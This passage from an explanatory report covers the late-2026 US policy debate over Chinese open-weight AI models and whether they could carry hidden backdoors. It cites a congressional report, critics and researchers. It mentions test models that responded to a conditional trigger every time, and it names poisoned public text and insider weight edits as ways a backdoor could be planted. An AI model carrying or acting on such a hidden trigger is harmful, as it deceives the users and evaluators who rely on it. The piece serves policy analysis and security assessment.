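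By November 2026, the argument had shifted towards who makes the models. In a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Republican chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar warned about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They argued that a model may be harder to trace than that equipment because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also found that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect."

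The chairs don't oppose open weights as such. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a standard for where models come from and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

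Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the companies the report uses as examples, did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies supported the report, arguing that companies will ignore security to save money.

Critics had questioned parts of this case before the report came out. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* said in July 2026 that no solid evidence had confirmed fears of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. It quoted the lawyer Jane Horvath, who doubted that a ban made sense, since the models are "raw materials" that companies can alter. Retraining can change a model's visible behaviour, such as censorship, but it is less dependable for removing a backdoor nobody has found.

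In KrASIA's *Why open weight AI is the new frontier*, the computer scientist Jason Corso called a planted backdoor "theoretically possible" but knew of no documented case. He also believed that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably. Mada's five coding models are strong evidence against that, because they responded to the trigger every time in tests. Still, nobody has publicly shown such a backdoor in a Chinese developer's official release.

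An article in Just Security argued against a ban but also against ignoring the risks, and called for more evidence. It noted that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and had found significant security vulnerabilities. A security vulnerability is not necessarily a backdoor, because a model that is easy to trick into harmful behaviour is dangerous even if nobody planted a backdoor in it.

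A ban based on a model's country of origin would also leave other ways to plant a backdoor. Strangers can post poisoned text that any developer, American or Chinese, may collect, and an employee can alter a closed model's weights. The developer of a closed model can run every test described here, perhaps more thoroughly than any outsider could. But its customers have to trust the results, whereas users of an open-weight model can have someone else repeat the tests on the same file.
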